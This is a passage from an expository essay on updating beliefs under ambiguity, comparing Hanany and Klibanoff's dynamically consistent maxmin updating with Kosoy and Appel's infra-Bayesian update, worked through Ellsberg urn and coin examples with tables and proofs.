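However, the later preferences no longer have the maxmin form. Suppose yellow pays 1 and red pays 0. Raising the payoff on black from 0 to 1 raises the lower expectation of the whole game from 0 to 2/3. Raising it again from 1 to 2 adds nothing, because the worst urn is now the one without black balls. After "not yellow", a maxmin agent values every bet that pays more on black than on red with the same measure, the one that makes black least likely. Both increases must therefore add the same amount, and the agent can stay indifferent to the second only if that measure gives black a probability of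 0. It would then prefer a sure payoff of 1/2 to a bet that pays 1 on black, although beforehand it preferred the bet, which gave the whole game a lower expectation of 2/3 rather than 1/2.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an updating rule cannot preserve the whole ranking if it always leaves the agent with maxmin preferences. One response is to let the later preferences take a more general form, as infra-Bayesian updating does by attaching the lost payoff to each measure as a number. Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the maxmin form and require less consistency.

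### Protecting only the chosen plan

Suppose the agent chose a plan $g$ from a set $B$ of available acts. Hanany and Klibanoff require that, after learning $E$, the agent still likes $g$ at least as much as any other act in $B$ with the same payoffs outside $E$. They don't restrict how it ranks the acts it rejected. They argue that a change in that ranking does no harm, because an agent can only reverse itself about something it planned to do.

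Their rules work as follows:

1. Find the measures in $C$ under which $g$ has at least as high an expected value as every alternative in $B$ that agrees with it outside $E$. At least one always exists if $B$ is closed under mixing.
2. Choose one of these measures, $P^*$, and update it by Bayes' rule.
3. Add the updates of any other measures in $C$ that give $g$ at least as high a value after $E$ as $P^*$ does, keeping the resulting set $C'$ closed and convex.

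For any such alternative $f$, we then have

$$\min_{Q \in C'} E_Q[f] \;\leq\; E_{P^*}[f \mid E] \;\leq\; E_{P^*}[g \mid E] \;=\; \min_{Q \in C'} E_Q[g]$$

The first inequality holds because $P^*$'s update is in the set, the second holds by the choice of $P^*$, and the equality holds because step 3 admits nothing worse for $g$ than that update. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon $g$.

In the urn game with 1 paid on yellow, the plan is to bet on black. If the agent may toss a coin to choose its colour, black does at least as well as every mixture only under a measure that gives black at least as much probability as red, so $P^*$ must have $p \geq 1/3$. The agent can keep the most urns by taking $p = 1/3$. It then keeps every urn with at least 30 black balls, and its probability for black after the news runs from 1/2 to 2/3. Black and the coin toss are then each worth 1/2, and red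 is worth 1/3.

If the agent can't randomise, it can keep more urns. Suppose it retains the measures with $p$ from $a$ to $b$. After the news, black is worth $a/(a + 1/3)$ and red is worth $(1/3)/(1/3 + b)$. Since $b$ is at most 2/3, red is worth at least 1/3, so black must be too:

$$\frac{a}{a + 1/3} \geq \frac{1}{3} \iff a \geq \frac{1}{6}$$

An agent that keeps every urn with at least 15 black balls values both bets at 1/3 and can carry out its plan. But if it had a coin, it would prefer the toss, so it needs the higher bound of 1/3 when mixtures are available.

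Hanany and Klibanoff add an option to show that no single updated set works for every problem. Suppose the agent may also take a sure payoff of 0.6 if the ball isn't yellow. Beforehand, it still prefers black if yellow pays 1 (black is worth 2/3 and the new option 0.6) and red if yellow pays 0 (red is worth 1/3 and the new option 0.2). The table gives the largest range of $p$ the agent can retain in each case.

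| Payoff on yellow | Options after "not yellow" | Plan | Values of $p$ the agent can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, black | black | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| 1 | red, black, mixtures | black | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 1 | the same and a sure 0.6 | black | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 0 | red, black | red | 0 to 2/3 |
| 0 | red, black, mixtures | red | 0 to 1/3 |
| 0 | the same and a sure 0.6 | red | 0 to 2/9 |

With just the two bets and their mixtures available, an agent could keep only $p = 1/3$ and stay consistent whatever yellow paid. When the sure 0.6 is also an option, the two ranges do not overlap.

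The event and the plan together don't determine the update. Suppose the plan pays 1/2 on red, 1 on black and 1 on yellow, so its lower expectation is 5/6. In one problem, the alternative pays 3/4 if the ball isn't yellow. In another, it pays 0 on red and 2 on black. The plan is best beforehand in both. If $\beta$ is the lowest probability the agent gives to black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, the plan is then worth $(1+\beta)/2$. For the plan to remain optimal in the first problem, this must be at least 3/4, so $\beta$ must be at least 1/2. In the second, it must be at least $2\beta$, so $\beta$ can be at most 1/3. The updated set therefore has to depend on the options the agent turned down. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this holds for maxmin agents in general, though the set need only depend on rejected options that agree with the plan outside $E$ and aren't dominated inside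 $E$ by another such option.

A stricter version of their condition also preserves ties. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the sure payoff is 2/3 instead of 0.6. Beforehand, the agent is indifferent between the sure payoff and black, and it picks the sure payoff. If it only has to remain content with that choice after updating, it can keep every urn in its set. If it has to remain indifferent, black must still be worth 2/3, so it can keep only the urn with no yellow balls. Preserving strict preferences is harder still, and no rule of this kind can do it in every problem.

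The rule that retains the most measures is the same as prior-by-prior updating for events on which the credal set is already rectangular. An agent can therefore use this rule for every event and discard measures only when rectangularity fails. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the updates.

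### Weaker links between earlier and later choices

Pires's axiom links the earlier and later rankings only loosely, but it still conflicts with keeping the plan. A bet on black that pays nothing on yellow is worth exactly 0 beforehand, so the axiom requires it to be worth exactly 0 after "not yellow", and the plan to bet on black fails. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the bet be worth at least 0 afterwards. With some standard conditions, this weaker axiom characterises all the rules that apply Bayes' rule to some part of the original set, and it allows the agent to value black at 1/2.

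Asano and Kojima study how much dynamic consistency an agent can have without giving up consequentialism. They work with capacities instead of sets of measures, and define two restricted forms of dynamic consistency. The upper-constrained form characterises the Dempster-Shafer rule, and the lower-constrained form characterises naive Bayes. In the urn example, an agent using the Dempster-Shafer rule keeps its plan when yellow pays the best prize, while an agent using naive Bayes keeps it when yellow pays the worst, so one condition cannot characterise both rules.

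Asano and Kojima also cite an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues (2012) in which significantly more people violated dynamic consistency than consequentialism. This counts against Hanany and Klibanoff's rules as a description of how most people update. It is weaker evidence about which condition a rational agent should give up, and Asano and Kojima consider it an open question which condition is more plausible.

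Galanis weakens dynamic consistency in a different way. He calls $f$ *revealed preferred* to $g$ if the agent likes $f$ at least as much as every mixture of the two. This is more demanding than liking $f$ at least as much as $g$, because an agent that values hedging may prefer some mixture to both. The term comes from trade, because if $f$ is revealed preferred to $g$, there are prices at which the agent could afford to exchange $f$ for $g$ but would rather keep $f$. The first half of his condition is that if $f$ is revealed preferred to $g$ beforehand, and the two acts agree outside $E$, the agent must still like $f$ at least as much as $g$ after $E$. The second half is that if the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ after $E$, then $g$ was not revealed preferred to $f$ beforehand.

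The first half characterises Bayesian updating of the beliefs that an agent's willingness to trade would reveal. The second corresponds to his weaker standard for the value of information, which the prior-by-prior agent fails in the urn game. Changing the updating rule doesn't help if the agent still satisfies consequentialism. The agent reveals a preference for black over red when yellow pays 1, and for red over black when yellow pays 0. An agent that chooses the same colour after "not yellow" in both games must therefore violate the weaker condition in one of them.

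Galanis does not require full consequentialism, however. His results on information allow the agent's ranking to depend on what it chose earlier, provided it has a *status quo bias*. This means that if it would prefer $f$ to $g$ after some earlier choice, it would also prefer $f$ to $g$ after choosing $f$. Experiments and studies of real markets have found such a bias.

### Knox's case for counting what did not happen

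Knox (2003) argues in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain* that consequentialism is appealing only when combined with the independence axiom. He thinks an agent that has given up independence will behave strangely if it ignores the cases that didn't occur.

In one of his examples, rectangularity forces the agent to have an imprecise probability for red in the three-colour urn. An agent that owned a ticket on red would then pay to exchange it for a lottery ticket with a known 1/3 chance of the same prize. With the hull of the full set, it would pay up to 2/9 of the prize, the difference between 1/3 and red's lower probability of 1/9.

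Another concerns repeated draws from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, with each ball put back. Red followed by black should be as likely as black followed by red, since the same urn produces both. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and it underlies most inference from repeated observations. Most measures in a rectangular set lack this property. Suppose the chance of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first draw and after either result. Pasting then produces a measure in which the chance of red is 0.6 on the first draw and 0.4 on the second, whatever the first result. Under this measure, the probability of red then black is 0.36, while that of black then red is 0.16.

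Knox's alternative uses a set of priors over the unknown parameters of a model, such as the urn's composition, and a single probability law for the data given each parameter value. The resulting set of measures need not be rectangular for the order in which the data arrive, so all the measures can be exchangeable. The agent selects the least favourable prior at the start and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it later faces a choice it hadn't considered, it returns to its full set of priors, which Knox does not consider inconsistent. It ranks the options as it would have at the start, counting the payoffs in cases that never happened.

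In the urn game, the procedure gives the right answer only if "least favourable" refers to the whole problem rather than to the chosen plan. The plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 under every measure, so every measure is equally bad for it, including the one with no black balls. An agent that selected that measure would become certain of red after learning "not yellow" and would drop its plan. A prior is least favourable for the whole problem if it makes the *best* plan as bad as possible. Betting on red wins with probability $1 - p$ and betting on black with probability 2/3, so the better of the two is least likely to win when $p$ is at least 1/3. The same measures support the plan in Hanany and Klibanoff's rule when the agent can randomise.

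### Same evidence, different choice

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same credal set for the urn, and each can bet on red, bet on black or toss a coin. Ana would have received 1 if the ball had been yellow, and Ben would have received nothing. Both hear "not yellow". If they follow Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, Ana bets on black and Ben bets on red. Their bets differ only because of a payoff Ana can no longer receive, which is the basis of the complaint about sunk costs. The lost payoff also affects bets that were not part of the original problem. If a stranger offered each of them a ticket on black for 0.40, Ana would buy it, and Ben would refuse if he had kept as many urns as he could.

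Hanany and Klibanoff reply that an agent can't avoid this if it wants to make Ellsberg's choices and carry out its plans. They follow Machina, who argued that once an agent departs from expected utility, the value of an outcome in one event depends on what would have happened in others. An agent that ignores that dependence when it updates is no longer acting on the preferences it started with. On this view, Ana and Ben were in different positions because Ana's bet on black was half of a hedge against the unknown number of yellow balls, and Ben had no such hedge.

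They also compare the drawbacks with those of giving up *reduction*, the assumption that an agent cares only about the payoffs its strategy leads to in each state. Some economists have reconciled the other two conditions by dropping reduction. But an agent without reduction treats uncertainty differently at different points in the tree, even if time doesn't matter in itself. And as long as the agent satisfies consequentialism, it still can't make Ellsberg's choices in the urn game.

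These replies explain why Ana and Ben should bet differently, but not why they should *believe* different things about the urn. Ana discards the urns with fewer than 30 black balls, and one could just about defend this as learning, since those urns made "not yellow" less likely. Ben discards the urns with more than 30, even though those urns made "not yellow" most likely and nothing he has heard counts against them. The retained set makes more sense as a way to carry out a plan than as a record of what the agent has learned. Hanany and Klibanoff come close to this reading when they describe their rules as a way to implement McClennen's resolute choice, with the difference that under their rules the agent's current preferences favour the plan.

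## How does the infra-Bayesian update keep the earlier plan?

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has to discard urns to keep its plan, because its later preferences must have the maxmin form. The alternative is to let the later belief contain more than probabilities. Alex Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, did this in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and its accompanying posts. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel worked out the detailed proofs and wrote the text.

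### A coin and two environments

Their introduction motivates the theory with an example. An agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has Knightian uncertainty about which. In COPY, it receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

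| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that updates prior by prior sees a worst case of 0 either way, so it is indifferent. Before the coin landed, it preferred the plan with "tails" by 0.5 to 0.25.

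The later calculation leaves out what the agent expected to earn if the coin landed tails, and the infra-Bayesian update includes it. The agent would have said "tails" in that case, which added 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The reward after heads is still multiplied by 1/2, the probability of heads before the toss. Saying "heads" is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

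### Measures that carry an offset

To do this in general, the agent has to store two extra numbers with each measure. One is the probability that the measure gave the observation. Prior-by-prior updating discards this number, so it treats a measure that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 the same as one that gave it 0.01. Kosoy and Appel keep the number by leaving the measures unnormalised, so after the update the first measure has a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.01.

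On its own, this can make things worse. A measure with little weight left yields low expected payoffs, so the minimum tends to fall on the members that made the observation unlikely. But most of the expected payoff under those members came from other observations, and the second number records that payoff.

An *a-measure* is a pair $(m, b)$. Here $m$ is a nonnegative measure whose total weight need not be 1, and $b$ is a nonnegative number, the *offset*. The name is short for "affine measure", because the value of an act is a linear function of its payoffs plus a constant:

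$$m(f) + b, \qquad \text{where} \qquad m(f) = \sum_{\omega} m(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

For a set $B$ of a-measures, the agent again goes by the worst case:

$$V(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in B} \big[\,m(f) + b\,\big]$$

A credal set is the special case in which every measure has weight 1 and every offset is 0. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described the weight as a record of how likely the agent was to end up where it is, and the offset as a record of expected utility in the cases that didn't happen. The full theory also allows some measures with negative parts and places further conditions on the set, but the calculations here don't depend on either.

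### The two steps of the update

Suppose the agent learns that event $E$ has occurred, and let $h$ be the payoffs its plan would have given it outside $E$. The update applies the same operation to every a-measure in the set.

1. It cuts the measure down to $E$ and adds the expected payoff outside $E$ to the offset. Writing $m_E$ for the part of $m$ inside $E$ and $m_{\neg E}$ for the part outside, $(m, b)$ becomes $(m_E,\ b + m_{\neg E}(h))$.
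2. It subtracts the same number $s$ from every offset, then divides every measure and every offset by the same number $w$, where

$$s = V(0_E h), \qquad w = V(1_E h) - V(0_E h)$$

The act $0_E h$ yields 0 inside $E$, so $s$ is the smallest offset left after the first step. The second step sets the value of a sure 0 to 0 and of a sure 1 to 1, as with ordinary probabilities.

The first step changes each a-measure separately, and the second applies the same operation to all of them. The method also handles unreliable reports. If state $\omega$ would have produced the report with probability $L(\omega)$, the agent keeps that fraction of the state's weight and uses the rest to calculate how much to add to the offset.

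### Why the ranking survives

After the first step, an a-measure that started as $(m, b)$ gives an act $f$ the value

$$m_E(f) + b + m_{\neg E}(h) \;=\; m(f_E h) + b$$

The right side is the value that the original a-measure gave to the completed act $f_E h$, which pays $f$ inside $E$ and $h$ outside it. This holds for every member, so the minimum over the updated set equals the minimum over the original set. Including the second step, the value of $f$ after the news is

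$$V_E(f) = \frac{V(f_E h) - s}{w}$$

Neither $s$ nor $w$ depends on $f$. If $w$ is positive, $V_E(f)$ is an increasing function of $V(f_E h)$, so the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ after learning $E$ exactly when it liked $f_E h$ at least as much as $g_E h$ before. This is dynamic consistency in both directions, for every pair of acts that agree with the plan outside $E$.

This requires the agent to give up consequentialism, since $V_E$ depends on $h$, but it doesn't require a rectangular set or a fixed schedule of announcements. If the agent learns two events in either order while its plan stays the same, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned both at once. By contrast, the rectangular hull of the urn's credal set restored consistency for an announcement about yellow but lost it for one about red.

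For a single probability measure $P$, the formula gives Bayes' rule:

$$V_E(f) = \frac{P(E)\,E_P[f \mid E] + m_{\neg E}(h) - m_{\neg E}(h)}{P(E)} = E_P[f \mid E]$$

The payoffs outside $E$ cancel, which is why a Bayesian can forget them.

With a single measure, $w$ is $P(E)$. With a credal set, $w$ depends on the payoffs outside $E$. If those payoffs are all 0, $w$ is the lowest probability that any member gives to $E$, and if they are all 1, $w$ is the highest. Kosoy and Appel interpret $w$ as how much the agent cares about what happens inside $E$, given what it would get outside $E$.

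Sometimes $w$ is 0 even though $E$ was quite possible. Suppose the urn's owner announces "black", and the plan paid nothing on the other two colours. The worst urn beforehand was the one without black balls, so every plan for what to do after "black" had a lower expectation of 0. The update fails because it would have to divide by 0. If the agent kept strictly to its earlier ranking, it would be indifferent between winning a prize and winning nothing, even though it knows the ball is black. An agent that updates prior by prior drops the measure that gave black probability 0 and takes the prize.

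Kosoy and Appel avoid most such cases by giving the agent several hypotheses, each of them a set of measures, and an ordinary probability for each hypothesis. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the value of an act is then the average of its worst-case values under the separate hypotheses. Let hypothesis $i$ have probability $\zeta_i$ and its own $w_i$. Applying the update to the average gives the new probabilities

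$$\zeta_i' = \frac{\zeta_i\, w_i}{\sum_j \zeta_j\, w_j}$$

which is Bayes' rule with $w_i$ in place of the probability of the evidence. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the urn's full credal set and 1/2 to the hypothesis that there are 30 balls of each colour. When it hears "black", the first hypothesis has $w = 0$ and drops out, the second has $w = 1/3$, and the agent wants the prize. The repair works only if some hypothesis makes the choice matter.

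### The urn with its offsets

In the urn game, the agent hears "not yellow" and then bets on red or black. Each possible urn starts as the measure $(1/3,\ p,\ 2/3-p)$ with an offset of 0. If yellow pays 1, the first step of the update removes the weight on yellow and adds it to the offset:

$$\big(\text{red } \tfrac{1}{3},\ \text{black } p;\ \text{offset } \tfrac{2}{3} - p\big)$$

A bet on red is worth $1/3 + 2/3 - p = 1 - p$, which is 1/3 at worst. A bet on black is worth $p + 2/3 - p = 2/3$ in every urn. In the urn with no black balls, a bet on black still has no chance of winning, but the offset of 2/3 keeps its value at 2/3. If yellow pays 0, every offset is 0, so red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0 at worst. The agent bets on black in the first game and on red in the second, as it planned.

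| Payoff on yellow | Offset | Red, before rescaling | Black, before rescaling | $w$ | Red, rescaled | Black, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2/3 - p$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | $1/3 - p/2$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The values before rescaling are the same ones the agent gave the two plans before the announcement, including the tie when yellow pays 1/2. After rescaling, the values in the first row match the Dempster-Shafer rule and those in the last row match naive Bayes updating. Each of those rules always uses the same payoff outside the event, while the infra-Bayesian agent uses the payoff its plan had there.

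The infra-Bayesian update also avoids a complication in Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, where the updated set has to depend on the options the agent turned down. When yellow pays 1, under the same a-measures, a coin toss between red and black is worth 1/2 and a sure payoff of 0.6 is worth 0.6. Black is worth more than either, at 2/3, so the agent keeps its plan whether or not these options are available.

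The update also keeps the earlier plan in their harder example, where the plan pays 1/2 on red, 1 on black and 1 on yellow. The plan has to be preferred to two alternatives, and no single set of probability measures could make it preferred to both. With the a-measures above, the plan is worth 5/6, the alternative that pays 3/4 on red and black is worth 3/4, and the alternative that pays 0 on red and 2 on black is worth 2/3.

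The offset makes this possible because it lets the worst urn depend on how much the bet pays. A bet that pays $x$ on black and nothing on red is worth $2/3 + (x-1)p$. If $x$ is below 1, the worst urn is the one with the most black balls, and if $x$ is above 1, it is the one with no black balls. With ordinary probability measures, the same urn is worst for every positive $x$.

### Two plans that both survive

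The update requires specifying what the agent would have done if $E$ had not occurred, which limits what it can achieve. Consider the earlier example of a ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if two coins match. The agent sees how the fair coin lands before deciding whether to buy, and the other coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose the fair coin shows heads. The remaining measure puts weight $\theta/2$ on a match and $(1-\theta)/2$ on a mismatch, so buying the ticket contributes

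$$0.6 \cdot \tfrac{\theta}{2} - 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{1-\theta}{2} = 0.5\,\theta - 0.2$$

The offset depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it would have bought the ticket, the offset is $0.3 - 0.5\,\theta$, and if it would have declined, the offset is 0. (The theory requires offsets that are never negative, so strictly we should first add 0.40 to every payoff. This raises all four values below by 0.40 and changes no comparison.)

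| If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have | Buying after heads, before rescaling | Declining after heads, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| bought | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| declined | −0.20 | 0 |

An agent that would have bought after tails should buy after heads, because the two purchases hedge each other. An agent that would have declined after tails should decline after heads, because buying would then be an unhedged bet on the unknown coin. The same holds with heads and tails swapped. "Always buy" and "always decline" are therefore both stable, and the update preserves whichever plan the agent already had, even though always buying is worth 0.10 and always declining is worth 0.

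A similar problem arises in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. Kosoy and Appel note that if the agent had foolishly committed itself to saying "heads" after tails, the update would lead it to choose whatever was best given that mistake. After heads, the agent would say "heads", which makes the whole plan worth 0.25, while "tails" would make it worth 0. The best plan available at the start was worth 0.5.

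So the agent has to find its best plan before the news arrives, by comparing whole policies. *Proofs section 2 3 updates decision theory*, a companion post, makes the dependence explicit in its technical version of the update. The update combines a policy for after the observed history with a policy already fixed for all other histories, then uses a given utility function to turn the policy for the other histories into an addition to the offset.

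In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that an agent with an ordinary credal set could choose its whole policy in advance and follow it. Such an agent could keep its plan without the infra-Bayesian update, but it would be McClennen's resolute chooser, acting against its current preferences whenever it had updated prior by prior. With a-measures, the agent's current preferences support the plan, and the agent can also use them to evaluate an option it hadn't foreseen. Knox's investor has to go back to the full set of priors to do that, but a-measures already store what matters about the cases that never happened, so the agent can forget the details of those cases.

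Kosoy has since expressed doubt that the theory needed the update rule, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* fits this view because it develops the theory of learning with credal sets alone, and introduces more general objects only for environments that contain predictors. Kosoy and Appel now recommend it over their own introduction, whose notation is obsolete.

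### Who found the rule first

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel wrote that they had come up with sets of distributions independently and found the existing literature later. They claimed two innovations they had not found elsewhere. One was the extra data that makes a dynamically consistent update possible, and the other was the connection with environments and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

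Kosoy later withdrew the first claim, acknowledging that the correct rule had appeared in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work. They had described it as a way of deriving one ranking of acts from another, without a-measures, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent. The formula for $V_E(f)$ confirms this, because it ranks $f$ and $g$ by the earlier values of $f_E h$ and $g_E h$, which is how Gilboa and Schmeidler defined their updates. They favoured always setting $h$ to the best possible outcome, whereas Kosoy and Appel set it to the payoffs the agent would actually have received if $E$ had not happened. Machina had emphasised in 1989 that an agent that departs from expected utility must take such payoffs into account to update consistently.

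The representation is still new. A set of a-measures describes the later preferences explicitly, in a form that the agent can update again or combine with other hypotheses. Kosoy now considers the main novelty to be the link with reinforcement learning and its consequences.

### Beliefs that depend on what the agent wants

Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent needs a utility function and a plan to update its beliefs, because it uses them to calculate an offset. The probabilities of its hypotheses also depend on them. Take the agent that divides its confidence equally between the urn's full credal set and the hypothesis of 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, hearing "not yellow" raises the probability of the credal set from 1/2 to 3/5. If yellow pays nothing, hearing it lowers that probability to 1/3. This difference makes no sense as a measure of evidence, because the prize for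 yellow has no bearing on what is in the urn.

Kosoy's general answer is that rational belief is subordinate to rational action, so beliefs should be judged by how well they guide the agent's choices. On this view, the new "probabilities" of 3/5 and 1/3 are weights for making decisions and need not depend on evidence alone.

A reader of the introduction asked whether some fact about the world should determine which a-measures an agent has, since the set otherwise seems chosen to rationalise the agent's behaviour. Kosoy replied that using a credal set means claiming that the true distribution lies inside it, and that the set guarantees a minimum expected utility if the claim is true. With a general set of a-measures, the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution.

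The urn shows what this means. When yellow pays 1, a bet on black is worth 2/3 after "not yellow". Suppose the true urn gives black probability $p$, and let $q$ be the chance of winning the bet now. The a-measure for that urn must give the bet a value of at least 2/3:

$$\big(\tfrac{1}{3} + p\big)\,q + \tfrac{2}{3} - p \;\geq\; \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \;\geq\; \frac{p}{1/3 + p}$$

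The guaranteed chance of winning is 0 if the urn has no black balls and 2/3 if it has no yellow ones. So the value of 2/3 guarantees very little about the bet the agent now holds, because it applies to the whole game, most of which may already be over.

Even so, a-measures are easier to defend as beliefs than the sets that Hanany and Klibanoff's rule produces. Under that rule, Ana, who would have received 1 on yellow, and Ben, who would have received nothing, disagreed about which urns were possible. With a-measures, before rescaling, they keep the same urns with the same weights on red and black, and differ only in the offsets, which describe payoffs.

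Their behaviour also differs less. Suppose Ana has bet on black, Ben has bet on red, and a stranger offers each of them a further ticket on black for 0.40. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, Ana would buy it. With a-measures, she still considers the urn with no black balls. Buying the ticket would lower the worst-case value of her position from 2/3 to about 0.53, so she refuses, and so does Ben. Their original bets still differ because of a payoff that neither can now receive, so the objection about sunk costs still applies.

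### Why obey a past self?

Another reader asked why the coin example assumes that the agent's past self was right. After the coin lands heads, the agent is indifferent between the two answers, though its past self wasn't. The reader then strengthened the objection by changing what "heads" earns after heads in REVERSE HEADS from 0 to 0.1. "Tails" could now earn 0, while "heads" earns at least 0.1 in either environment. The earlier plan is still to answer "tails", which scores 0.5 against 0.3 for "heads".

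In another challenge, the agent learns about the coin toss only after making its decision. At first it knows only that "heads" pays 1 and "tails" pays 0 in world A, and the opposite in world B. It is indifferent and decides on "heads". Then a voice explains that a fair coin had landed heads, and describes what the agent would have faced after tails. The two worlds are COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The agent's options and their payoffs have not changed, yet if it would have said "tails" after tails, it should now change its answer. One reply was that this seems right to anyone who would have committed to the new answer before the toss. That is true, but it will persuade only people who already accept the standpoint from before the toss.

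Kosoy replied to the first reader that priors are subjective for a Bayesian too, so one could equally ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, and some philosophers say they needn't. Kosoy still thought it worth asking what an agent would do if its past self could enforce its opinions on all its successors. The agent would update by Bayes' rule if it had a single prior, and by the infra-Bayesian rule if it had a set of priors.

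I don't think the two cases are as similar as this suggests. A Bayesian's past and present selves agree about every bet on what is still unknown, and neither has to consider payoffs the agent can no longer receive. The maxmin agent's past self recommends "tails" partly because of a reward for an outcome that didn't happen. This gives its present self a reason to object, which a Bayesian's present self never has.

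Kosoy's other argument is better, though it applies mainly to people who design learning algorithms. They judge an algorithm by a guarantee about its total performance, calculated from its starting beliefs. That guarantee may fail if the algorithm abandons its plans partway through, so the designer has a reason to want consistency whatever the algorithm would prefer later. Someone who only wants to know what to believe about an urn doesn't have this reason, because no such guarantee is involved.

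Kosoy also grants an exception when a past self has reason to trust its successor's judgement over its own, for instance because the successor will have had longer to think. This leads towards *radical probabilism*, the view that a rational change of belief need not come from learning any particular fact. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake with a firmer opinion, without being able to name any new evidence. Radical probabilists still constrain such changes, for example by requiring that an agent's present expectation equal its expectation of what it will later expect.

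Kosoy would handle such changes by treating thought as a source of evidence. In a proposal called Turing reinforcement learning, an agent runs computations and updates on their results as it would on observations. Its beliefs about the outside world, viewed alone, would seem to shift for no reason, but the usual update rule applies once the computations are included. A defender of radical probabilism agreed that one can often describe a change of mind this way, but wanted a theory that covers rational changes without having to identify the hidden evidence. The defender suspected that a broader theory could include both approaches, perhaps one that models beliefs as a market with separate buying and selling prices. Nobody in the exchange had such a theory, and Kosoy wanted to see one that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism before giving up the update.

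## What do convexity, closure and upper completion contribute?

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plan in the urn game because each measure has an offset. Kosoy and Appel formally define a belief as an *infradistribution*, a set of measures with offsets that meets seven conditions. Three of these are convexity, closure and upper completeness. These three don't make the agent keep its plan, but they pick out one set from the many that lead to the same choices, which helps with proofs and computation.

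The definition also allows negative weights. An *sa-measure* is a pair $(m, b)$ in which $m$ may give some states negative weight, as long as the offset $b$ is at least the total size of the negative weights. For example, a weight of −0.3 on black with an offset of 0.3 is an sa-measure. Payoffs in the original version of the theory lie between 0 and 1, so the negative weight subtracts at most 0.3 from an act's value, and the offset adds 0.3. In the same way, every sa-measure gives every act with payoffs in this range a value of at least 0.

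### The seven conditions

A *minimal point* of a set is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. The worst-case value of an act is the *infimum* of its values over the set, the largest number that none of them falls below.

| Condition | What it rules out | Effect of imposing it on worst-case values |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty | a belief with no members, which would make every act infinitely good | none, if the set has a member |
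| Closed | a set that comes arbitrarily close to a point without containing it | none |
| Convex | a set that contains two points but not their averages | none |
| Upper complete | a set that we can leave by adding an sa-measure to a member | none |
| Positive minimal points | a minimal point with negative weight on some state | changes them, if the set fails |
| Bounded minimal points, or the weaker condition that values vary uniformly continuously with payoffs | values that react too sharply to small changes in payoffs | changes them, if the set fails |
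| Normalised | a sure 0 worth something other than 0, or a sure 1 worth something other than 1 | rescales them and keeps the ranking |

The fifth condition excludes beliefs under which the agent would dislike winning. For example, the single pair with weight −1/2 on red, weight 1 on black and an offset of 1/2 makes a bet on red worth 0 and no bet worth 1/2. Adding points that don't change the value of any bet cannot repair this belief.

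The sixth condition comes in two strengths. In the stronger form, the total weight of the minimal points has an upper limit $\lambda$, so raising every payoff by 0.01 raises an act's value by at most $0.01\lambda$. In the weaker form, a small enough change in payoffs still produces as small a change in value as we like, but no fixed multiple need work everywhere. A toy example with only one state separates them. Suppose the agent values a payoff of $x$ at

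$$\sqrt{x} \;=\; \inf_{0 < s \leq 1}\left[\frac{x}{2s} + \frac{s}{2}\right]$$

Each $s$ gives a pair with weight $1/(2s)$ and offset $s/2$. The weights grow without limit as $s$ approaches 0, and a payoff of 0.0001 is worth 0.01, a hundred times as much. This belief passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. Kosoy and Appel require only the weaker test, which is always met when there are finitely many states. They call a belief that passes the stronger test *bounded*.

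Normalisation can always be restored unless a sure 0 and a sure 1 have the same value. In that case, nothing the agent does can improve its worst case, so the update has to divide by 0.

### Adding points without changing any choice

Taking the convex hull, closure or upper completion of a set enlarges it without changing any worst-case value, and the proof takes only a line or two.

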